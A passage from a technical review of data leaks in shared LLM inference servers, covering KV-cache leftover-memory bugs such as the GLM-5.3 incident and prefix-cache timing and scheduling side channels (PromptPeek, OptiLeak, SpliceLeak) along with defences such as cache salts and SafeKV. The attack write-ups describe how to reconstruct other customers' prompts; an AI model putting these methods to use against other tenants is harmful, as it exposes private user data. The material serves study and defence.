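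An ordinary programming error can cause any of these without an attacker. The engine often doesn't detect the problem, because old keys and values have the same format as new ones and the arithmetic works on both.

### Prefill and decode on separate machines

The condition is harder to maintain when one machine fills the cache and another reads it. NVIDIA's documentation for its Dynamo serving software describes how SGLang divides the work:

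1. A decode server receives the request and forwards it to a prefill server.
2. The decode server reserves cache pages for the prompt and sends their numbers to the prefill server.
3. The prefill server processes the prompt and writes the keys and values directly into those pages. It uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card writes to another machine's memory without going through that machine's processor.
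4. The decode server repeatedly checks whether the transfer has finished, then starts producing tokens.

vLLM moves the data the other way round, according to llm-d, an open-source project for serving models on clusters: the decode server fetches the cache from the prefill server. With SGLang's method, the decode server must not reassign a page while a write to it is still under way. With vLLM's, the prefill server must not reassign a page that the decode server is still reading. Either way, one machine has to know when another has finished, even if the customer has cancelled the request in the meantime.

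### The GLM-5.3 leak at Cloudflare

Cloudflare launched GLM-5.3 on its Workers AI service on 27 August 2026, with separate prefill and decode servers. The model's context window, the longest text it accepts, was 1,048,576 tokens, but the cache pool on the prefill servers had room for only 681,280, or 65% of that. Cloudflare knew this before launch but expected SGLang to reject any prompt that didn't fit. Its tests checked status codes and streaming, but not whether the answers were correct.

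Cloudflare's setup for the previous model, GLM-5.2, could explain how such a gap might arise. It stored the weights in 8 bits on prefill servers, using about 88 GB per GPU, and in 4 bits on decode servers, using about 52 GB. It also kept the prefill cache in 16 bits and the decode cache in 8. Both choices leave room for fewer tokens on a prefill server. If Cloudflare did the same for GLM-5.3, a prompt could fit on the decode server but not on the prefill server.

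According to Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Workers AI Leak* (2026), which quotes the company's report of 26 October, SGLang marked an oversized prompt as rejected and replaced it with a one-token placeholder. A later check tested whether the request had finished, but not whether SGLang had rejected it, so the request continued. Cornelißen explains that the prefill server then wrote only one page, while the decode server read every page it had reserved. With 64-token pages, for example, a 700,000-token prompt reserves 10,938 pages, and 10,937 of them would have kept their old contents.

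Those contents came from other customers' recent requests to the same model. The model used them as its context and wrote a fluent reply, which reached the customer with HTTP status code 200, the standard code for success. This happened 155 times, always with prompts longer than 681,280 tokens.

Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the fault deliberately, though doing so would have been easy. A 700,000-token prompt costs about a dollar at Cloudflare's list price of $1.40 per million input tokens, but an attacker would have had little control over whose text came back.

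Another SGLang user had reported the bug on 6 July, seven weeks before the launch, but described it as garbage output rather than a data leak. The mistake is understandable, because on a server with only one user, the leftover text would be the user's own.

Gadi Evron, a researcher at the security company Knostic, reported the leak through Cloudflare's bug bounty programme late on 8 September. The next day Cloudflare declared an incident, reproduced the leak within 25 minutes and withdrew the model from public use at 14:00 UTC. It restored public access at 19:40 with a corrected configuration and a patched engine. On its status page that day, Cloudflare mentioned only increased errors. It published a full account almost seven weeks later but, according to Digital Matters, did not say in it whether it had contacted the affected customers.

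### What Cloudflare and SGLang fixed

The prefill pool now holds about 2.04 million tokens, roughly twice the context window. The patched engine rejects oversized prompts before any data moves between machines, and Cloudflare compares the pool size with the context length before each deployment. Either check alone would have prevented the 155 replies.

SGLang's developers also found a wider class of faults, which they call "distributed use-after-free", in which one machine keeps using memory that another has already released. If a customer cancels a long request during the transfer, the decode server may free page 9041 and assign it to another customer. A write still on its way from the prefill server can then replace part of the second customer's context with the first customer's text.

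Cornelißen reports that this class affects default configurations going back to the 0.4 series of early 2025, but only where prefill and decode run on separate servers. Version 0.5.21 protects installations that transfer the cache with the Mooncake or NIXL libraries. Those that use MORI need version 0.5.22, released on 19 October, and a few corrections came only in 0.5.23. Older series do not get the fixes.

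According to PyTorchKR's *SGLang v1.0.0 공개* (2026), SGLang 1.0 refuses some settings that the 0.5 versions changed or ignored after a warning. If that policy applied to cache size, a server like Cloudflare's would not start. Operators can make the comparison themselves, because SGLang prints the pool size in its start-up log. They have to repeat it whenever they change the weights, the number format or how they split the model across GPUs, since each of these changes how much memory is left for the cache.

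### Two older cases

Leftover data caused a leak at ChatGPT in March 2023, in a part of the service unrelated to GPUs. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* (2023) traces the leak to the library that connected the company's servers to Redis, a database that keeps data in main memory. Many requests shared each connection, and the library matched replies to requests by their order. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before reading the reply, the reply stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection received it.

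The stray reply was usually of the wrong type and caused an error, but occasionally the type matched and the server accepted another user's data as valid. A change that OpenAI made on 20 March greatly increased the number of cancelled requests, and some users then saw the titles of other people's conversations. Others may also have seen payment details, including names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers, for 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers active during a nine-hour window. The library's maintainers fixed the bug, and OpenAI added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it.

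Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) revealed that some GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination did not clear *local memory* between programs. Local memory is a small, fast area where a program keeps the numbers it is working on. An attacker's program could copy whatever a victim's program had left there, even if the two ran in different processes or containers. SecurityWeek quotes Trail of Bits as saying that such an attack can take fewer than 10 lines of code.

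SC Media reports that the flaw leaked about 5.5 MB each time an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT GPU ran a piece of code, and about 181 MB per language model query. Trail of Bits used the leaked numbers to reconstruct a chatbot's replies as the victim received them. The reconstruction was imperfect, and in one case noted by TechRepublic it produced "Facebook" where the chatbot had written another company's name.

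The attacker had to run code on the same machine at the same time as the victim, so a customer who only sends prompts could not have carried out the attack. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run most commercial inference, said its products did not have the flaw. Apple fixed it in its A17 and M3 processors, Qualcomm and Imagination issued patches, and AMD announced an optional mode that clears local memory between processes. Programmers can also clear the memory at the end of their own GPU code, but TechRepublic warns that they must check that the compiler doesn't remove the clearing instructions. A compiler may remove a write if nothing reads the result.

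Clearing the KV cache would not have prevented either of these leaks. Leftover data can be in any component that handles a request, including the disk. Cloudflare (2026) disclosed in September that its container service could expose disk data from previous workloads.

### Zeroing the cache

The most direct remedy for the KV cache is to fill each page with zeros before another customer can use it. The time this takes depends mainly on memory bandwidth. NVIDIA's H200, the GPU on which Cloudflare tested Kimi K2.6, has a peak bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second. Zeroing 1 GiB of cache, enough for 8,192 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B, would take

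$$\frac{2^{30}\ \text{bytes}}{4.8 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes/s}} \approx 0.22\ \text{ms}.$$

This is a small fraction of the time it takes to generate a reply. For example, a batch of 64 requests to that model, each with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token reply, takes about 3.6 seconds to decode at peak bandwidth. The finished requests leave about 21 GB of cache, which takes 4.4 milliseconds to zero, or roughly 0.1% of the decode time.

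Real writes are slower than the peak, and the estimate leaves out the time to start the operation and wait for it to finish. Pages scattered across memory may also take longer to clear than one continuous block. The 0.22 milliseconds covers clearing only one copy. The same keys and values may also be on the prefill server, in main memory or on a solid-state drive, which is far slower to overwrite.

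Even if zeroing took ten times longer than estimated, it would take about 1% of the decode time. Losing the prefix cache would usually add more time. In Addagada's measurements, reusing 2,119 cached tokens saved 117 milliseconds on a single request. A service that zeroes every page when its request ends loses all such savings, including those within one customer's conversation. It can avoid most of this loss by recording which tenant last used each page and zeroing the page only when it passes to another tenant.

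An engine can zero a memory page when it releases the page or when it next allocates it. Zeroing on release removes the data sooner, which matters if an intruder later reads the whole memory. Zeroing on allocation leaves the old data in place until the engine reuses the page, which could take hours on a quiet server, but it also removes anything that a delayed write added while the page was free.

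Either method would have kept other customers' text out of the 155 replies, but the replies would still have been wrong. In a standard attention layer, an all-zero key gets a neutral score instead of being ignored, so thousands of empty positions would have diluted the placeholder's influence on the answer. With zeroing, a bug can therefore cause wrong replies instead of a leak, which is a great improvement, but someone still has to find the bug. Zeroing also can't stop a delayed write that arrives after the page has a new owner.

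### Checking who owns a page

An engine can check that a request is entitled to each page before reading it, instead of erasing old data. Cloudflare's page tags, introduced before the leak, work this way. The company measured a throughput loss of under 1% and a rise of at most 0.80% in 95th-percentile response time. The test used a mid-sized model with two prefill and two decode servers, prompts of 8,192 tokens and replies of 1,000 tokens. The check runs as a separate operation before the attention computation, because combining the two would have created a race between groups of GPU threads. Cloudflare turns the check on separately for each deployment.

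The tags would probably not have stopped the GLM-5.3 leak, because the decode server had properly reserved the pages for the oversized request. Detecting old contents in those pages requires a record of what the prefill server wrote. Even a token count would have helped, since the decode server expected hundreds of thousands of tokens and the prefill server had processed one.

SGLang can optionally have the decode server check the cache it received against a checksum, a short number computed from the data. If a page never arrived or changed on the way, the checksum should not match. Cornelißen notes that the option is off by default because of its overhead and does not yet work with every model architecture.

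All these checks guard against bookkeeping errors, not against an intruder who can run code inside the engine.

### Starting again from a clean state

Page-level remedies cover only the KV cache. The engine process may also hold prompts in its queues, text buffers and error messages, and programmers can't easily list every such place. Ending the process discards all of these copies at once. If a replacement takes 16 seconds to start, as Kim and colleagues measured with a warm container, restarting every hour uses only 0.4% of the GPU's time. This limits how long leftover data can build up, but the customers served within that hour still share a process. Restarting after every request would separate them, but starting a fresh instance for each one would use much more of the GPU's time.

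*Groundhog: Efficient Request Isolation in FaaS* (Alzayat, Mace and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that cleans a process without restarting it. Groundhog is designed for serverless functions, small programs that a cloud provider runs on demand. Providers normally reuse a function's process for the next call, so a bug can leak one user's data into another user's result.

Groundhog first starts the function and runs it once on dummy data to load all the libraries into memory. It then saves a snapshot of the process's memory and processor registers. While a real request runs, the operating system marks every memory page that the function changes. After the function replies, and before the next request can begin, Groundhog pauses the process, copies the original contents back into the marked pages, removes any memory the function added and resets the registers.

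Restoring only the changed pages is much faster than loading a whole snapshot. In tests with 58 functions, Groundhog increased response time by a median of 1.5%, and by 7% at the 95th percentile. Throughput fell by a median of 2.5%, and by 49.6% at the 95th percentile. The overhead mostly affects throughput because Groundhog restores memory after the reply is sent. Users on a quiet server never wait for this, but on a busy server it delays the next request. The overhead is highest for short functions that use a lot of memory.

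The method suits the parts of an inference service that handle one request at a time on a CPU, such as a program that parses uploaded files. It suits a GPU engine much less, because Groundhog restores main memory but not GPU memory, and it assumes that a process handles one request at a time and doesn't need to keep any data afterwards. A shared engine handles dozens of requests at once, so restoring the whole process to its starting state would always destroy someone's unfinished reply. Running one request at a time would avoid this, but it would give up batching.

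### Proving that nothing remains

All these remedies require customers to trust the provider to erase their data. In *A Verified Confidential Computing as a Service Framework for Privacy Preservation* (2023), Hongbo Chen and colleagues try to replace some of that trust with a proof. They define a property called *Proof of Being Forgotten*, which a service satisfies if it doesn't leak a user's secret data to unauthorised parties while it runs and leaves no trace of the data when it finishes. They then identify constraints on a program and prove that these guarantee the property.

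Their framework then applies those constraints to real Rust programs that run inside a trusted execution environment. It represents each task as a fixed series of stages, from receiving the encrypted data to returning the result and erasing any remaining data. Rust's type system, which checks a program before it runs, rejects code that takes the stages out of order. A separate verifier checks that the rest of the program follows the constraints. Chen and colleagues found that these protections slowed programs only slightly.

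A customer also needs to know that the provider is running the verified program. *Attestation* can confirm this. The processor signs a statement of which software the machine has loaded, and the customer compares it with the published version. The guarantee then depends on the hardware and the proof's assumptions instead of the provider's word.

The framework would be difficult to apply to a large inference engine. It covers programs written to fit it, whereas SGLang and vLLM combine Python, GPU code and third-party libraries and change every few weeks. A prefix cache also breaks the rule that nothing remains after a request, because it keeps data for later requests. A provider could aim for the weaker property that only the same tenant can access the remaining data, but the proof would then have to cover the cache and every copy of it on other machines. The Cloudflare leak began with a mismatch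 between two servers, so a proof about either one alone would not have ruled it out.

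## How a shared prompt cache reveals another customer's text

Erasing leftover memory does not prevent every leak between customers, because a prefix cache deliberately keeps the keys and values of earlier prompts to speed up later prompts that begin the same way. If customers share the cache, one can send a text, time the reply and learn whether someone else recently sent the same text. This can happen while the engine works as designed, and no customer directly receives another's data.

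### What a fast reply gives away

The time saved grows with the length of the match. Song, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, estimated the saving for a single token on an A100 GPU, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so computing one token takes

$$\frac{2 \times 7 \times 10^{9}}{312 \times 10^{12}\ \text{per second}} \approx 0.045\ \text{ms}.$$

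Reading a token's keys and values from memory takes about 0.35 microseconds, less than a hundredth of the time needed to compute them. By this estimate, a match of 1,000 tokens saves about 45 milliseconds, a difference any client program can measure. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the estimated saving is about ten times larger.

What an observer can learn from this depends on what they already know. An observer who has a complete text can test whether anyone sent it. For example, an employer could check whether someone pasted a particular memo into a shared assistant. Addagada points out that the test takes one request, however long the text is.

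An observer has to guess an unknown text to reconstruct it, and the number of guesses needed depends on how the cache matches prompts. vLLM matches blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess produces no signal until all 16 are right. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens, there are about $10^{83}$ possible blocks, far too many to try. SGLang's radix tree can match any number of tokens, so an observer can confirm the first token before guessing the second. Sixteen tokens then take at most $16 \times 152{,}000$ guesses, or about 2.4 million, and using a language model to rank the likely next tokens cuts this to a tiny fraction.

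Large blocks offer much less protection to prompts built from a template. Addagada gives the example of a banking application that always asks the model to show the transactions for a certain account in a certain month. The observer knows the wording and has to guess only the account number. An eight-digit number has 100 million possible values, or between 10,000 and a million if the observer knows the digits that identify the branch. If the observer already has a particular customer's account number, checking it takes only one request.

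An attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, so repeating a guess can produce a hit even if nobody else sent that text. The attacker therefore has to clear the cache between measurements or learn enough from the first one.

### The first reconstructions

Song and colleagues were one of the first two groups to report the problem to SGLang's developers, in September 2024. They targeted system prompts, the instructions that an application's developer places before each user's question, by timing replies from SGLang 0.3.0 over a local network. With one measurement per guess, they recognised 88% of cached tokens and wrongly flagged 10% of uncached tokens as cached. With ten measurements per guess, they recognised 99% and wrongly flagged 0.3%.

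A language model trained on similar system prompts proposed each next token. Recovering a token took 5.57 guesses and 111 queries on average, or about 20 queries per guess. Even among the more successful half of the 200 target prompts, the attack recovered an average of 11.6 tokens, about one short sentence. Its best result was 81 tokens. The paper's headline recovery rate of 89% is therefore not the share of prompts recovered in full. The attack stopped after 80 wrong guesses at any position, so the quality of the guesses limited it more than the timing did.

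The same paper covers semantic caches, which store finished answers. A hit takes milliseconds and a miss can take seconds, so the difference is much easier to detect. The test distinguished hits from misses with 81.4% accuracy with one try and 95.4% with five.

In *I Know What You Asked*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented PromptPeek, an attack that relies on the order of replies instead of their timing. Under SGLang's "longest prefix match" scheduling policy, the server first handled the waiting request that had the longest cached beginning. It therefore answered a request with a correct guess at the victim's text before those with wrong guesses, and the order of the replies revealed which guess had matched. The attacker must share a server with the victim and know the scheduling policy and the model's vocabulary, but needs no special access.

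On a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, PromptPeek reportedly succeeded 99% of the time when the attacker knew the prompt's template and wanted the user's input, 98% when the attacker knew the input and wanted the template, and 95% with no prior knowledge. These figures count partial recoveries as successes. With no prior knowledge, the attack fully recovered 899 of 1,000 plain instructions but only 56 of 180 templates from a commercial prompt marketplace, whose odd symbols and typos made them hard to guess.

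Knowing the prompt's template also reduced the average number of guesses per token, from between 126 and 212, depending on the type of prompt, to between 50 and 132. In one example, the attacker knew that a fitness prompt had fields for gender, age, weight and height, and recovered all four with 60 requests. The number of guesses varied widely between words. The first part of "Frankish", for example, took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

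InputSnatch, another attack from 2024, also exploited templates and filled in one field at a time. According to Addagada, it extracted the disease from 62% of medical prompts under realistic limits on time and requests, but free-form descriptions of symptoms from only 13.5%. Against semantic caches, it succeeded in 43% to 100% of cases across thirteen areas of law. Addagada warns against comparing such percentages between papers unless the attackers had the same goal and the same prior knowledge.

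Default settings have changed since these experiments. vLLM 0.26 no longer supports one-token blocks, and SGLang 0.5.16, which Sun and Xiao tested, admits requests in order of arrival by default. PromptPeek as published would therefore work only if the operator had chosen longest prefix match. Commercial services also usually limit cache reuse to one account, so the risk there is mainly between users of the same application or reseller.

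### Better guesses and reused documents

Poor guessing limited the early attacks, so a model that guesses better can recover more text from the same leak. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *OptiLeak*, trained such a model to target users whose field of work the attacker knows, such as doctors at a hospital that runs its own model. They first trained a small language model on public questions from the field, then trained it further with a focus on words it still predicted poorly. For example, after "Patient presents", the model ranked "skin" only 478th among possible next tokens. Hard-to-guess specialist words like this often contain the sensitive part of a prompt.

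The table shows the average number of requests per recovered token, using a guesser with 3 billion parameters against SGLang with longest prefix match.

| Victim's questions | Untrained guesser | Trained on similar questions | Trained on finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical examination (MedQA) | 42.0 | 21.6 | 51.9 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 628.5 | 208.7 | 966.6 |
| Finance (FinanceBench) | 240.8 | 19.3 | 19.3 |

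The largest improvement was in finance, by a factor of 12.48. Ordinary training on financial text produced nearly all of it, reducing the number of requests needed to 20.8 before the second stage began. Within a limit of 1,000 requests, the trained attacker recovered 90% of the finance prompts instead of 2%, but only 31% of the medical research prompts. Training on the wrong field made the attack worse than no training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the guesser would also work with reply times on engines that serve requests in order of arrival, but they did not test this.

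Another attack from 2026 targets a different kind of cache. Many applications look up documents and insert them into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The documents usually follow private text that differs from user to user, such as a profile, so an ordinary prefix cache cannot reuse them. In one experiment, the timing difference fell from 17.68 milliseconds to 0.06 for an observer who guessed the document but not the profile.

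Some newer software, such as the caching library LMCache, can reuse a document's stored keys and values wherever the document appears in a prompt. It loads them in pieces of 256 tokens and recomputes any leftover tokens. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, found that the time to first token then rises in steps, by about 38.6 milliseconds for each full piece and 0.13 milliseconds for each leftover token. Their attack, SpliceLeak, uses this pattern to estimate the length of the private text. It then guesses that text backwards from the document, relying on the engine to recompute less when a guess is right.

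The attacker has to share a server with the victim and know or guess which document the victim retrieved. The paper reports as few as 63 requests per token and up to 100% success, but the best results come from cases with few possible answers. For instance, when the attacker knows the template and only the patient's diagnosis is missing, there may be fewer than ten candidates. The length estimate is also a weak point, because the guessing stage needs the exact length and the measurements only place it within 30 tokens.

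### Saved time passes to other requests

In all the attacks above, the attacker observes the request that contains the guess. Sun and Xiao instead examined what happens to the time a cache hit saves. If other requests are waiting, the engine starts the next one earlier, then the one after that, and so on. Each request queued behind the hit therefore gains the full saving rather than a share of it.

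On an otherwise idle vLLM server with Llama-3.1-8B and an L40S GPU, a 1,024-token cache hit made each of the 16 requests queued behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner. Those requests shared no text with the victim's. An observer could send them from a different account, so delaying the response to the hit would not hide it.

A request that just misses one step has to wait for the next, so a cache hit can speed up the requests behind it by much more than the computing time it saves. In one arrangement, a 16-token hit made seven of the eight requests behind it finish one step sooner, which saved each 156 to 162 milliseconds. The reply time for the request containing the guess barely changed.

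To compare such readings, Sun and Xiao use the *one-shot advantage*, which measures how well an observer can tell from a single probe whether a text is in the cache:

$$A = \Pr[\text{answers "cached"} \mid \text{cached}] - \Pr[\text{answers "cached"} \mid \text{not cached}].$$

An observer who always gives the same answer or tosses a coin has an advantage of 0, one who is right 99% of the time in both cases has 0.98, and a perfect observer has 1. In the experiment with the 16-token hit, the probe's own reply time gave an advantage of 0.07, while the reply times of the requests behind it gave 0.987.

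A low advantage also limits reconstruction. Suppose that the secret is one of several equally long candidates, which differ in at most $d$ segments aligned with the cache's blocks. If the provider's system uses the text only for cache lookups, and no observer can detect any segment with an advantage above $\varepsilon$, then the probability of guessing the secret is at most

$$\mu + (1-\mu)\,2d\varepsilon,$$

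where $\mu$ is the probability of the likeliest candidate before any probing. For four equally likely candidates that differ in one segment, an advantage of 0.05 raises the limit from 25% to 32.5%. A high advantage does not guarantee that anyone can reconstruct a prompt, because that takes many probes and the victim's text must stay in the cache throughout.

### Results under realistic traffic

On a busy server, other customers' requests change response times, so an observer can no longer rely on the absolute delay. Sun and Xiao surrounded the probe with short requests, which they call listeners, and noted which listeners finished in the same step. When the probe skips work, the listeners that finish together change. This method does not depend on the length of the queue, but it works best if no other request arrives during the short burst of requests.

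To test it, Sun and Xiao replayed conversation traffic that Microsoft's Azure cloud service recorded in 2023. At half the server's capacity, other customers sent 2.3 to 2.9 requests per second, and typically about 40 to 50 requests were running. The listeners gave an advantage of at least 0.98 for texts of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 tokens at every load up to half capacity. In an earlier version of the test, the advantage for 256-token texts was only 0.50 to 0.94. After correcting the design, Sun and Xiao repeated the experiment with all settings fixed in advance and again obtained advantages of at least 0.98.

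At 2.27 other requests per second, no other request arrives during a burst of about 98 milliseconds roughly 80% of the time, since $e^{-2.27 \times 0.098} \approx 0.80$. When one did arrive, it usually didn't make the reading wrong. In a later analysis, interrupting requests caused a wrong reading in 24 of 44 cases when their length fell within a certain range, and in 3 of 180 cases otherwise.

False alarms were rare, but they matter when few of the texts being tested are in the cache. An observer who answered "cached" only when the reading was clear did so in 732 of 733 trials with a cached text and in 1 of 782 without one. The data are compatible with a false alarm rate of up to 0.61%. At that rate, a "cached" answer is right 62% of the time if one candidate in 100 is in the cache, and 14% of the time if one in 1,000 is. The method is therefore better for checking a particular text that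 someone already suspects is cached than for searching a long list of candidates.

Other deployments gave weaker results. The table shows the advantage at a quarter and at half of capacity.

| Deployment | Tokens in the text | Quarter load | Half load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two instances, routing by cache | 1,024 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Four instances, routing by cache | 1,024 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Four instances, routing by cache | 4,096 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
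| Two instances in rotation, one probe | 1,024 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Four instances in rotation, one probe | 1,024 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| One instance on an H100 GPU | 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| One instance on an H100 GPU | 16,384 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs | 4,096 | 0.98 | 0.44 |

A load balancer that routes by cache sends each prompt to the instance that already holds the prompt's beginning, so an observer's probe reaches the instance holding the victim's text. If the balancer rotates between instances instead, a single probe often reaches the wrong one. Honest customers' prompts then miss the cached text just as often, so the provider loses much of the benefit of caching. An observer who sent a probe to every instance recovered an advantage of 0.34 to 0.84.

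With the 70-billion-parameter model, the observer's own requests contributed to the drop at half load. They contained 60,000 to 80,000 tokens, overloaded the engine and pushed the victim's text out of the cache in 37% to 54% of the trials where it should have been cached. Lost cache entries also made detection less reliable on a single L40S at three quarters of capacity, where the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. A larger token budget per step makes short texts harder to detect. On RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, where vLLM allows 8,192 tokens per step instead of 2,048, the advantage for 1,024-token texts was at most 0.45.

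In one test, a victim asked questions about 48 Wikipedia articles divided into 429 passages, and an observer had to identify which of four passages the system had retrieved first. The observer was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half load, compared with 25% by chance. The observer knew when the victim asked each question, which would often be unrealistic. A retrieved passage can reveal the subject of a private question even though the passage is public.

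Sun and Xiao did not test commercial services, whose step budgets and routing are mostly unknown to outsiders. Under load, they tested only whether a known text was in the cache and did not try to reconstruct prompts token by token.

### Whether a busy server hides the signal

Two months earlier, Abu Bakar (2026) reached a seemingly opposite result in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*. The experiments ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA GB10, using a vLLM server that was also serving real users. Each trial measured how long the server took to answer a prompt before and after its text was cached. Background programs called workers added artificial traffic.

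The study expresses the difference as Cohen's $d$, the gap between the average times divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_{\text{uncached}} - \bar{x}_{\text{cached}}}{s}.$$

With no added traffic, $d$ was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 with two workers adding traffic and to 0.08 with eight, though the decline between two and eight was too small to distinguish from chance. The cache still saved time, but varying delays from other requests hid the savings.

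Abu Bakar also calculated the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen uncached reply takes longer than a randomly chosen cached one. A value of 0.5 means that response times are no better than chance for telling the two apart. The AUROC was 0.650 without added traffic, fell to 0.531 when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, and rose to 0.574 when they were almost always present. Intermittent traffic may hinder an observer more than steady traffic because the two measurements in a pair are more likely to be taken under different conditions. A follow-up that alternated between light, medium and heavy traffic found the same order, so changes in real use during the day are less likely to have caused the pattern.

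The result held on a second vLLM system with two GPUs, where four workers reduced $d$ from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small tests on SGLang were inconclusive because other work was already using the same GPUs in both, so there was no quiet period for comparison.

Both papers timed the reply to the probe, and both found that this time loses most of its value under load. In Sun and Xiao's tests, it gave an advantage between -0.03 and 0.19 for a 1,024-token text at a quarter and at half of capacity. Abu Bakar's AUROC figures can be put on roughly the same scale. If slower replies are consistently stronger evidence of a miss, no cut-off time can achieve an advantage above $2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1$. That limit is 0.30 without added traffic and 0.06 at its lowest point.

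Sun and Xiao's much higher figures come from the listeners, which Abu Bakar did not use. Contention therefore makes the probe's own reply time unreliable, but it does not necessarily hide cache hits. It is still unclear how well listeners would work on Abu Bakar's server, because the number of workers is not enough to work out what share of its capacity was in use.

Heavy load also reduced how much text PromptPeek could recover. Wu and colleagues found that the length of the recovered prompts stayed about the same up to 200 simulated users, who together sent less than one request per second, and fell sharply beyond that. The extra traffic filled GPU memory, and the engine discarded the victim's text before the attacker could finish guessing it. Storing more of the cache in main memory or on disk would remove that obstacle for the attacker.

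Abu Bakar explicitly does not recommend contention as a defence. Traffic also varies during the day, and some providers keep cached text for up to 24 hours, so an observer can often wait for a quiet period.

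## Separating or disguising shared caches

A provider can stop customers from reusing each other's cached text, or let them share it and try to hide that cached text is processed faster. Separation is simple and effective, but the provider must process the same text again for each customer. Much of the research is on ways to avoid some of this repeated processing.

### How a cache salt works

A cache salt separates tenants without dividing the memory between them. According to vLLM's documentation, a request can include a salt, which the engine adds to the hash of the first block. Suppose two clinics, A and B, use the same engine with 16-token blocks and send the same 48-token prompt. The hashes in this table are invented and shortened to four characters.

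| Block | Either clinic, no salt | Clinic A, with its salt | Clinic B, with its salt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2c9b | 7f3a | 51d8 |
| 1 | 8a17 | c210 | 0b6e |
| 2 | f05d | 9e44 | e7f1 |

Without salts, B's request finds all three of A's blocks and gets a fast reply. With salts, A's and B's hashes for block 0 differ, and because each hash depends on the one before it, their hashes for blocks 1 and 2 differ too. B's lookup fails at block 0, as it would if A had never sent the prompt. Clinic A can still reuse its own blocks.

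The salt has to be a value that other tenants cannot supply. If it were simply the account number, and the gateway accepted whatever salt a client sent, clinic B could enter A's number and match A's blocks. In Addagada's design, KVGov, the server instead derives the salt for tenant $p$ as

$$\sigma_p = \text{HMAC}_K(p),$$

where HMAC is a hash that depends on a secret key $K$, known only to the server. This takes about 1.3 microseconds longer than an ordinary hash.

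The same idea works for SGLang's radix tree, where each tenant gets a separate root, and for caches that match whole prompts exactly. Semantic caches instead need a separate search index for each tenant, because different salts don't make two prompts less similar in meaning. Every layer of the service also has to use the salt. Sun and Xiao point out that timing reveals hits again if engines share a storage layer whose keys omit the salt.

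Salting uses more memory as well as more computing time. If 100 tenants of Llama-3.1-8B use the same 2,000-token instructions, each needs its own 125 blocks of 2 MiB, which takes about 24 GiB in total instead of 250 MiB for one shared copy. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that separate caches for each user increased the time to first token by 2.3% to 8.9% for a model with 13 billion parameters and by 8.3% to 38.9% for one with 70 billion.

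The loss from salting depends on how much cache reuse occurs across users rather than within one user's requests. In the multi-turn chats that Chu and colleagues examined, the cache reuse rate was 31.5% within a user's own requests and 9.5% across users. In single-turn tasks, the rates were 0% and 63.1%. A chat service therefore loses much less from salting than a service that runs one fixed template for thousands of customers.

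### Where providers draw the boundary

Most large providers already separate caches by some kind of account. OpenAI said when it introduced prompt caching that organisations do not share caches, and its guide *Prompt Caching 101* (Jaiswal, 2024) specifies that members of the same organisation do. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that other providers use different boundaries. Anthropic recently narrowed its boundary from the organisation to the workspace, a subdivision of an organisation. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI separates caches by subscription, Amazon Bedrock by account and Google's Vertex AI by project. vLLM shares its cache among all requests unless the operator sets salts, an option its developers added after a public report of the timing leak in 2025.

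These boundaries don't separate users who reach the provider through a single account, such as a reseller's customers. Sun and Xiao report that they and others have found relays that merge their clients' identities in this way when forwarding requests to a provider.

An attacker behind such a relay may not need to measure response times. OpenAI's usage records list how many prompt tokens came from the cache (1,920 out of 2,006 in the company's example). If the relay passes these records on, its customers can see cache hits directly. The price can also reveal hits, since OpenAI discounts cached tokens by up to 95%.

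Developers should also check whether a setting that identifies users keeps them apart. OpenAI's forum post *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter* explains that the service chooses a machine by the organisation and a hash of roughly the first 256 tokens. Setting the `user` parameter can improve this grouping and give faster responses through more cache hits, but that is not evidence that it separates users.

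Sun and Xiao recommend that providers accept an isolation key from the reseller or application and use it as a salt, because only they can determine which of their users may see each other's data. If a provider doesn't accept such a key, the developer can get a similar effect by putting a secret random string for each user at the top of every prompt. Addagada notes that two 2,119-token prompts share about 124 blocks if they first differ at token 1,990, but none if they first differ at token 5. The string would therefore keep different users' prompts from sharing blocks. This would include the blocks for the application's instructions, so the developer would pay full price for those more often.

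### Sharing text that looks harmless

Chu and colleagues' system, SafeKV, treats every new cache block as private to the user who created it. Detectors then check the text in the background, and other users can reuse the block only after it passes. The first detector looks for patterns such as email addresses and takes about 0.1 milliseconds. A language model with 1 billion parameters then looks for less obvious personal data, which takes about 113 to 125 milliseconds. If the small model's result is uncertain, SafeKV checks the text with the large model that serves users, which happens for fewer than 8% of requests. Users don't wait for these checks, which delay only the sharing of blocks.

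SafeKV achieved 1.36 to 2.66 times the throughput of separate caches. On DeepSeek-R1, the time to first token was 118% longer with separate caches than with unrestricted sharing, and 34% longer with SafeKV.

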